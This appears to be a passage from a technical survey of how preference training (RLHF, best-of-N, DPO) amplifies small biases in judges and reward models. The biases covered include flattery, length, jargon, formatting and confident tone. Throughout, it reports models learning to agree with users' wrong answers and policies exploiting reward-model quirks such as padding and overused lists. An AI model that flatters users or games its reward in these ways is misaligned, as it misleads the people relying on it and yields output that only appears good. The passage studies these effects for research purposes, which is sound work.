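Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to the chatbots Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time. The chatbots' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

Part of this difference may come from consistency. Other impressions and inattention will often outweigh a person's slight bias toward flattery, but a chatbot with an equally slight bias may apply it the same way in pair after pair. This matters if a developer uses the choices as training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flattery gets a score difference of zero if the choices are evenly split, but 1.39 if the judge prefers the flattering answer 80% of the time. A consistent judge can therefore turn a slight bias into a large score difference before anyone has trained a reward model.

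The data behind the four reward models came largely from judges of this kind. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data. Judges chose the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but people made few of them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who judged the 81,973 pairs in the collection. An older reward model called ArmoRM judged 59,539 of them, or 73%. GPT-4 judged 8,504, and people judged 13,930, or 17%. Nearly half of the human share consists of safety examples, in which a fixed rule prefers refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. That leaves 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, in which people rated general helpfulness. (Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models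 learned from version 0.2 of the collection, whose composition may differ slightly.)

For the ArmoRM pairs, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. Half of these prompts were mathematical. Better solutions to them may well have contained more numbered steps and technical terms, so the 54.4% for jargon doesn't necessarily mean that any judge liked jargon itself. Liu and colleagues did find one sign of bias in ArmoRM, which often scored answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. When they selected pairs for the collection, they manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores.

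It is therefore hard to blame the reward models for distorting human preferences about jargon. The crowdworkers who rejected jargon in 79% of the rewritten pairs did not label the training data, and most of the judges who did were models. The reward models also did not amplify the preference for jargon in that data. The training labels favoured jargon in 54.4% of pairs, while the reward models favoured it in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs.

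The rate for structure did rise, from 65.5% to 89.5%, but even a small bonus for lists decides most rewritten pairs because the two answers differ in little else. In ordinary pairs, differences in correctness and many other attributes can easily outweigh a list.

### Correcting the reward models with extra pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. They used between 500 and 1,000 altered pairs per attribute. When the attribute was structure or jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs.

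The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

Almost all the gain in agreement with people came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Only these two changes are clearly larger than sampling error, and the vagueness result relies on the researchers' own judgments. For length, the reward models became 15 points less likely to score the longer version higher, but disagreement fell by only about 3 points, so they did not get much better at predicting which long answers people would reject.

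Disagreement rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. These changes are within the margin of error, but one would expect them from the method, because every altered pair has the attribute in the rejected answer. Training therefore lowers the reward for the attribute even when people like it, as they do structure. A combined correction for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as the separate ones and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether its answers would have improved.

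### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three of the recent models belong to a family introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which also presented 26 million curated preference pairs and reported that the family did well on a test of resistance to style biases. One of the three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study.

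The table gives the results of three tests. The length test uses the school mathematics solutions described earlier and compares a concise or wordy correct solution with a wrong one about as long as the concise version. In the hedging test, the correct answer starts with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the table gives the drop in accuracy. In the agreement test, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right.

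| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Wordy correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Reward model favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
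| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The older model shows the classic length bias. It does no better than chance at telling a correct solution from a wrong one of similar length, but it usually scores the correct solution higher when that solution is wordy. The four newer models penalise wordiness, one of them so heavily that it scores a wordy correct solution above a wrong one only 56.2% of the time. Fein and colleagues think this comes from curating the training data to counter a preference for long answers. A test that checks only for undue reward for length would miss this penalty. Some of the penalty may be justified, however, because a fairly small language model wrote the longer solutions and may have made them worse as well as longer.

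On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the newer models' rewards still rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations do not establish that a length bias survives alongside the penalty, because they pool answers to different prompts, whose rewards have no common zero point, and because longer answers may be better. Training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length was much weaker, with an average magnitude of 0.10 across the five models.

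The penalty for hedging is more consistent. On the school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it in 99.3% of cases, although a sensible judge would prefer the hedged version. The reward models also preferred direct answers on questions they could not answer correctly. When Skywork-Llama-8B got a question wrong, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 87 to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. There are exceptions, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

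Reward models also still favour agreement with a mistaken user. The newer models did so less than the older one, but even the best switched to the user's wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model had got right without the user's suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer cannot explain the switch.

Fein and colleagues also describe two previously undocumented biases in reward models. When a question listed the possible answers, the newer models tended to score the correct one higher if it came first, while the older model favoured the last position. This bias changed accuracy on mathematics questions by 4 to 37 points. The second bias is for or against the writing style of particular language models. To estimate how much an answer resembled a language model's own writing, they measured how much more probable it was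 under that model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward was as large as 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models, although its average size was only about 0.1.

To remove a bias, the researchers edited the reward model's internal activations. For length, they averaged the activations for wordy solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted that direction from the activations before the model computed a score. This raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B scored wordy correct solutions above wrong ones from 56.2% to 75.5%. The same procedure cut the older model's rate for wordy solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to chance. It also removed most of the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a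 point.

This treatment did not work for agreement with the user. On mathematics questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the treatment, but only 27.6% of the time afterwards. On questions it had got right, the rate at which it went along with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Users are often right, so agreement with them is evidence that an answer is correct, and the reward model does not seem to represent agreement and correctness separately.

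### Which biases come from the judges

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even when the judges have no preference for length. In the earlier example, 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones contain an analogy. Suppose that judges always choose the answer with an analogy, and choose at random if both or neither have one. In 64% of pairs of a long and a short answer, only the long one has an analogy, and in 4% only the short one does. Judges choose at random in the remaining 32%, so the long answer wins half of those. In total, it wins 64% plus 16%, or 80%, of the pairs.

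A reward model that can detect length but not analogies will fit these choices by giving long answers a bonus of 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% preference, while one that can detect both will give length no bonus. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call this kind of reliance on length a shortcut in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whether the reward model uses the feature that judges cared about or one that merely accompanies it. Test pairs from the same source will not reveal which feature it uses, because the difference appears only when the two no longer occur together.

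People seem to like long answers on leaderboards but dislike them in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. The reason may be that ordinary long answers often contain more information, while the experiment's rewrites were meant to add only words. A reward model that has learned from ordinary pairs to prefer longer answers will also reward padding, even though the judges who compared those pairs might have rejected it. In that case, the judges' choices were reasonable and the error arose in the reward model.

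The preference for structure comes most clearly from judges, since people chose the structured rewrites as often as the reward models did. The preference for confidence probably starts with judges too, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. How much the reward models add to it is unclear, because Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the hedged pairs. The tolerance for jargon could come from the AI judges or the reward models, and the available data cannot separate the two. The penalty for wordiness seems to come from developers trying to correct a preference for wordy answers.

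A reward model's preference for a position in a list is hard to trace to any judge. The three Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study went through the same preference training but started from different language models. On the mathematics questions, moving the correct answer from one end of the list to the other changed the accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B by 4.4 points, that of Skywork-Qwen-8B by 7.5 and that of Skywork-Llama-8B by 24.3. Their rates of siding with a mistaken user also ranged from 23.7% to 43.1%. Differences in the judges cannot explain this variation, so some of it must come from the underlying language models and what each learned from the same choices.

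## How optimising a reward multiplies a small preference

A policy trained on a reward model's scores will usually produce more of whatever scores highly. The third premise also requires the attribute to grow by more than the judges' preference for it. Suppose that 30% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt contain a numbered list, and that judges prefer an answer with a list to one without it 55% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model has learned this preference exactly, so a list adds 0.20 to the score, and that nothing else affects the reward.

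The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.20/β), where β is the KL coefficient. The odds start at 30 to 70. The table shows the resulting odds for this case and for one in which only 1% of the reference answers have a list.

| Optimisation | Odds multiplied by | Lists, from a 30% start | Lists, from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 1.22 | 34% | 1.2% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% | 7% |
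| RLHF, β = 0.05 | 55 | 96% | 36% |
| Best-of-4 | varies with the start | 76% | 4% |

The judges' preference is the same in every row. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the corresponding result for a choice between two outcomes and concludes that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority's preference. It points out that some variety is worth keeping even when nobody cares much about it, as in the choice between two synonyms. A judge with hardly any preference between them will choose each almost equally often, but a policy with a small β will use one of them nearly all the time.

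### The change in frequency is a covariance

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result, for any attribute and any reward. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the attribute, for example 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for an answer without one. The best policy gives each reference answer a weight of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the normaliser $Z(x)$, which is the average weight under the reference policy. The average of $g$ under the trained policy is therefore

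$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Subtract the average of $g$ under the reference policy and put both terms over $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

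The numerator is a covariance, so an attribute becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in the reference policy's answers with large weights. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't detect the attribute. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that when an attribute that judges did not favour tended to accompany better answers, training amplified it, and that the effect disappeared once the attribute and answer quality were no longer correlated.

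For a yes-or-no attribute, let $p$ be its frequency under the reference policy. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of answers with the attribute and $m_0$ the average weight of answers without it. The change in frequency is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

In the list example with β at 1, we can set the reward of an answer without a list to zero. Then $m_0$ is 1, $m_1$ is 1.22 and $Z$ is 1.067. The frequency of lists rises by 0.21 × 0.222 / 1.067, or 4.4 percentage points, from 30% to about 34%. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the attribute by $m_1/m_0$. Shapira and colleagues use the same ratio to calculate a penalty that would cancel the increase.

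The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the attribute. A model that reliably corrects users' mistakes before preference training is therefore fairly well protected against a small bonus for agreement. This protection is limited because the odds still grow by the same factor. With β at 0.05, an attribute that appears in 1% of answers rises to 36%.

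*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats RLHF's dependence on the reference policy it starts from as a bias in its own right. If the reference policy gives one of two answers 99% of the probability, judges' preference for the other can have almost no effect on the trained policy. Experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B showed this bias.

### Average rewards and rare high scores

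When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the result simplifies to

$$\text{change in frequency} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r) \;=\; \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \text{reward gap}.$$

Under weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the attribute becomes more or less common. In the list example, the approximation predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 4.4. The approximation fails at β = 0.05, where it predicts a rise of 84 points, because lists would then appear in 114% of answers, which is impossible.

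Under strong optimisation, the reward gap can also wrongly predict whether an attribute will become more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where a few answers with very high rewards reverse the result. For instance, if every answer with a list has a reward of 1, while 99% of the answers without one have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 3, the gap is 0.97 in favour of lists. With β at 1, the share of answers with lists rises from 30% to 49%. With β at 0.2, it falls to 0.2%, because the exponential weight of the rare answers with a reward of 3 exceeds that of everything else. An attribute that lowers the average reward can likewise become more common, so a developer cannot conclude from the average that strong optimisation will reduce it.

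### Winning most comparisons is not enough

To connect the reward gap to judges' choices, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer has the attribute and the other does not. For sycophancy, a mixed pair contains an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. They define the mixed-pair statistic as the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

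If the judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, each of these log-odds equals the difference between two scores, and their average, $B$, equals the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that $B$ is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

A high win rate does not guarantee a positive $B$, because a near-certain loss is much larger in log-odds than a slight advantage. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are ordinary and beat a correction 61% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 55% of mixed pairs overall, but their weighted average log-odds are −0.06, because the ordinary ones have log-odds of 0.45 and the absurd ones −4.6.

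The negative gap reduces agreement only when optimisation is extremely weak. With β at 100, the policy agrees very slightly less often, but agreement rises from 30% to 38% with β at 1, and to 97% with β at 0.1. The policy stops producing the absurd answers and produces more of the ordinary agreeing ones, which judges prefer to corrections.

Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, $B$ has to exceed 0.22. A uniform 55% lean gives a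 $B$ of 0.20, so even this small error voids the guarantee, although the gap may well be positive anyway.

### Best-of-N uses only the ranking

In the list example, best-of-4 returns an answer without a list only if all four answers lack one. This happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the user gets a list the other 76% of the time. A bonus of 0.0001 would give the same result as the bonus of 0.20, because the procedure uses only the order of the rewards and ignores how strongly the judge prefers lists.

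Shapira and colleagues prove the general result for best-of-N. Let $U(y)$ be the share of reference answers whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. Provided there are no ties, the change in the average of $g$ is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

As N grows, the weight $U^{N-1}$ concentrates on the very top of the ranking, so the attribute spreads if it is over-represented there.

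The size of the bonus does matter once other things affect the reward. Suppose other qualities, such as correctness and clarity, vary independently of lists and spread the rewards along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A list bonus of 0.20 then seldom decides which of four answers comes first, and best-of-4 raises lists only from 30% to about 34%. In ideal RLHF, however, the independent qualities multiply $m_1$ and $m_0$ by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio, so β = 0.1 still raises lists to 76% even as the other qualities improve.

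### Measuring the gap for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on comparisons made by people, scored all 128 answers.

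The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. This share alone does not determine whether agreement becomes more common overall, because that also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model's ordinary answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. This was partly inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. Still, gaps measured on answers written to instructions might not have carried over to another model's ordinary answers. After PPO, the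 same model also agreed with users more often than it had before. This is consistent with the theory, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward gap from the effects of everything else that changed in training.

The reward gaps may partly reflect tone. An instruction to support the user probably produces more encouraging and less hedged answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. In some of their prompts the user suggests the correct answer, and one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so agreeing with the user was not always a mistake.

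### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to study because a program can count lists and bold words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced its effect from the preference data through the reward model to the policy's answers. They removed every pair containing a given format from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format.

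| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Seven added pairs in a thousand were enough to give a reward model a clear preference. They had an unusually strong effect because they all favoured the same attribute and the two answers in each pair differed only in that attribute. The cleaned dataset also contained no examples that could have taught the opposite preference.

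Zhang and colleagues next trained a language model using a reward model that preferred bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. They compared PPO with two forms of DPO. Offline DPO learns from a single batch of answers from the starting model, while iterative DPO collects new answers from the current model in each of three rounds.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
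| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| After iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| After PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Odds are the fairer comparison because bold text was almost absent before training. PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 79 and the odds of a list by 2.4. Under the formula, equal reward gaps would multiply the odds by equal factors. The reward model preferred bold text about as often as it preferred lists, but these win rates do not measure the size of either reward gap, so the gap may have been larger for bold text.

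A similar change can occur without the biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues also list two models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using reward models trained on larger collections of preference data. One used bold text in 41.5% of answers and the other in 7.9%, and both used lists in about half. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with their PPO. Formatting increased with both methods, so the increase is a poor guide to how correctness changed.

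The effect was smaller with best-of-N. For a language model that already tended to use formatting, increasing N raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are much smaller than the one in the list example, as one would expect when many other things affect the reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of emojis only on judges and reward models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in 87% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win, while one widely used reward model preferred it in only 15%. Optimising for that reward model would probably remove emojis.

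According to OpenAI's *where the goblins came from*, a reward signal that favoured creature words led ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins too often. The company retired a "Nerdy" personality setting in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. A slight preference for creature words could have been enough to cause this, but OpenAI's account does not measure how strong the original preference was.

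### Length in early RLHF

The best-known early evidence concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three kinds of preference data. In one of these, WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer one only 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model trained on these judgments scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72. After PPO, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens to 230.

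To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rise within groups accounted for just 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Tripling the KL coefficient increased the overlap and raised the share to 15%. Answers also grew only to 120 tokens, as the theory would predict for a larger β.

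In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length reward did slightly better than the learned one.

One result suggests that the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while training on the length reward gave 118 tokens and won 56%. The training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

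To test whether the imbalance in the data was responsible, they also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For Stack Exchange, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model. Judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. For the synthetic conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A slight imbalance in the labels explains the first case well, but the second reward model must have learned to favour length for some other reason. These are old, small models, and several newer reward models penalise wordiness, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how today's models behave.

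### Amplification and over-optimisation

Researchers often discuss amplification together with *reward over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall. Either can occur without the other. In the list example, the share of answers with lists rises from 30% to 96%, but quality stays the same because lists don't affect it there. A policy can also get worse by exploiting scattered errors in the reward model that share no recognisable attribute.

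Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation by letting a large reward model stand in for the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the answers with the gold one. Let $k$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

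$$k\,(a - b\,k) \;\text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad k\,(a - b \log k) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder.

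An attribute can spread to every answer long before such a decline. If 30% of the reference policy's answers contain lists, a policy that always writes a list but otherwise answers as the reference policy does has a KL divergence from it of only 1.2. Best-of-8 sampling produces about the same divergence. Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments went up to about 10.

Gao and colleagues' curves show how well a small reward model imitates a large gold model as a policy is optimised harder against the small one. Their set-up therefore also cannot detect when training amplifies a bias that both models share. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers appears to improve.

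If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, optimisation selects partly for noise, and the answers improve by less than their scores suggest. A superficial attribute can act as this noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of learned reward brings, on average, half a point of true reward. In this simple model, over-optimisation never lowers the true reward, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs a further explanation.

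*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when a reward model is wrong mainly about high-quality answers, the policy performs acceptably at a small KL divergence but gets much worse as the divergence grows. These errors also matter for amplification, because strong optimisation gives most of its weight to the highest-scoring answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which answers a developer should get labelled to repair a reward model before optimising against it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict, before any training, how human ratings will change under weak optimisation of a fixed reward.

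### Real training is not ideal

Shapira and colleagues' theorem describes the exact solution to the training objective with a fixed reward. A sceptic could object that no developer reaches this solution, so the multiplication may be mainly theoretical.

The objection is right about the size of the effect. If the reward again follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1, the formula calls for answers that score, on average, ten standard deviations above the reference policy's. A training run will not find them. Zhang and colleagues' PPO run started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, at which a reward gap of 0.05 should multiply the odds of a list by about 150, but the odds rose by a factor of only 2.4. Some of this shortfall may come from prompts where a list scores badly, but the run probably did not come close to the optimum.

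The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If we double the scores in the list example and keep β at 0.1, the share of lists becomes 96% instead of 76%. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different policies, and developers who rescale rewards during training change the strength of optimisation even if they don't mean to.

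The direction of the effect is more robust, but it also has complications. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over training on checkable tasks with random rewards. PPO-style algorithms limit, or "clip", how much each update can change a word's probability, and the limit allows larger absolute increases for words that are already likely. Some researchers think this can amplify a model's existing habits even with random rewards. Others found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to flaws in the evaluation. If the first group is right, optimisation can strengthen a common attribute without any reward gap, which the ideal theory rules out.

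In practice, training uses an estimate of the KL penalty, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites evidence that several common estimators push training in a slightly wrong direction. Even an exact penalty would not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward. Without any penalty, the ideal policy in the list example would write a list every time, and only the length of the training run would limit how close the model gets to that policy.

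Many developers train in rounds, and some also replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round, as Zhang and colleagues did in iterative DPO. The increases in log-odds then add up. Three rounds with β at 0.3 raise the share of lists from 30% to 76%, the same as one round with β at 0.1, although the effect of each round looks mild on its own. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds can correct bonuses that the judges never intended. But if the judges do prefer lists 55% of the time, the new comparisons will contain the same preference, and the next round will multiply it again.

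## Direct preference optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the judges' choices, so it has no separate reward model that could add biases of its own. But the policy still has to fit those choices, and its implicit reward can come to favour an attribute just as a reward model's score can. In the ideal case, DPO ends at the same policy as RLHF. Suppose again that judges choose an answer with a list 55% of the time and that β is 0.1. DPO fits these choices when a list adds 0.20 to the implicit reward. Since the implicit reward is β times a change in log-probability, the log-odds of a list have to rise by 2.0, which raises the share of answers with lists from 30% to 76%. The second and third premises then describe a single step, because fitting the judges' preference for lists also makes the policy write more of them.

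This result assumes that the data cover every answer the policy might write and contain enough choices to measure each preference precisely, but real datasets do neither.

### Fixed answers and one-sided labels

In RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, and nothing scores what the policy itself would generate. Each update also changes the probabilities of many answers outside the training pairs, and the loss does not directly limit those changes.

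DPO can amplify superficial attributes less when it trains on a fixed dataset, because the policy cannot search for unusually high-scoring answers and then repeat them. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, offline DPO added far less bold text than PPO. But iterative DPO, which used fresh answers from the current model, added slightly more than PPO. Using fresh answers seems to have affected the amount of bold text more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

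The labels cause a different problem, because most pairs have only one recorded choice, which makes it look as if the chosen answer would win every time. The loss on such a pair is 0.60 at an implicit reward gap of 0.20, 0.11 at a gap of 2.2, and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so a policy that fits each pair separately can always lower the loss by making the rejected answer less probable. This is true for any β, which only changes how far the probabilities have to move to produce a given gap. In RLHF, the reward model can also become overconfident, but once its scores are fixed, the KL penalty sets a definite point at which the policy should stop. A DPO policy stops mainly because developers use a small learning rate and a limited number of steps.

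When many pairs share an attribute, the risk depends on how consistently it predicts the label. If answers with lists win 55% of the pairs where only one answer has a list, the other 45% pull the implicit reward of a list back towards 0.20, even though each pair is labelled only once. If the chosen answer always has the attribute and the rejected one never does, no pairs counteract the growth of that reward.

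### Length and the sum over tokens

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average and β is 0.1. The implicit reward is then 0.2 for a 100-token answer and 0.6 for a 300-token answer. If the tokens become less probable instead, the longer answer has the more negative reward. The sum magnifies any small change that applies throughout an answer, but it does not favour long answers by itself.

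Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO exploits length heavily in both dialogue and summarisation. The implicit reward correlated with length much more strongly on answers from outside the training data than on the training answers. A developer who checks the implicit reward only on the training data could therefore miss the problem.

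Their remedy subtracts a penalty α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the usual implicit reward plus $\alpha|y|$ and a term that cancels within each pair. The loss becomes

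$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The added term accounts for part of the judges' preference through length, so training does not have to change the policy to fit that part. For example, suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time when it is 100 tokens longer. With α at 0.002, the added term is 0.20, which corresponds to that 55% preference, so the probabilities the policy gives the two answers need not change. Park and colleagues reported that the penalty prevented length exploitation while keeping the gains in quality. When they controlled for length, win rates improved by up to 20%.

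Another approach divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so the implicit reward becomes a per-token average. The 100-token and 300-token answers above then have the same reward. This removes the magnification, but if judges prefer long answers, the policy can still learn to produce them, for instance by delaying the token that ends an answer. Dividing by length also changes the scale of β. With answers of 200 tokens, a β of 5 in the normalised loss has roughly the same effect as 0.025 in the ordinary one.

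### Two ways for an attribute to gain weight

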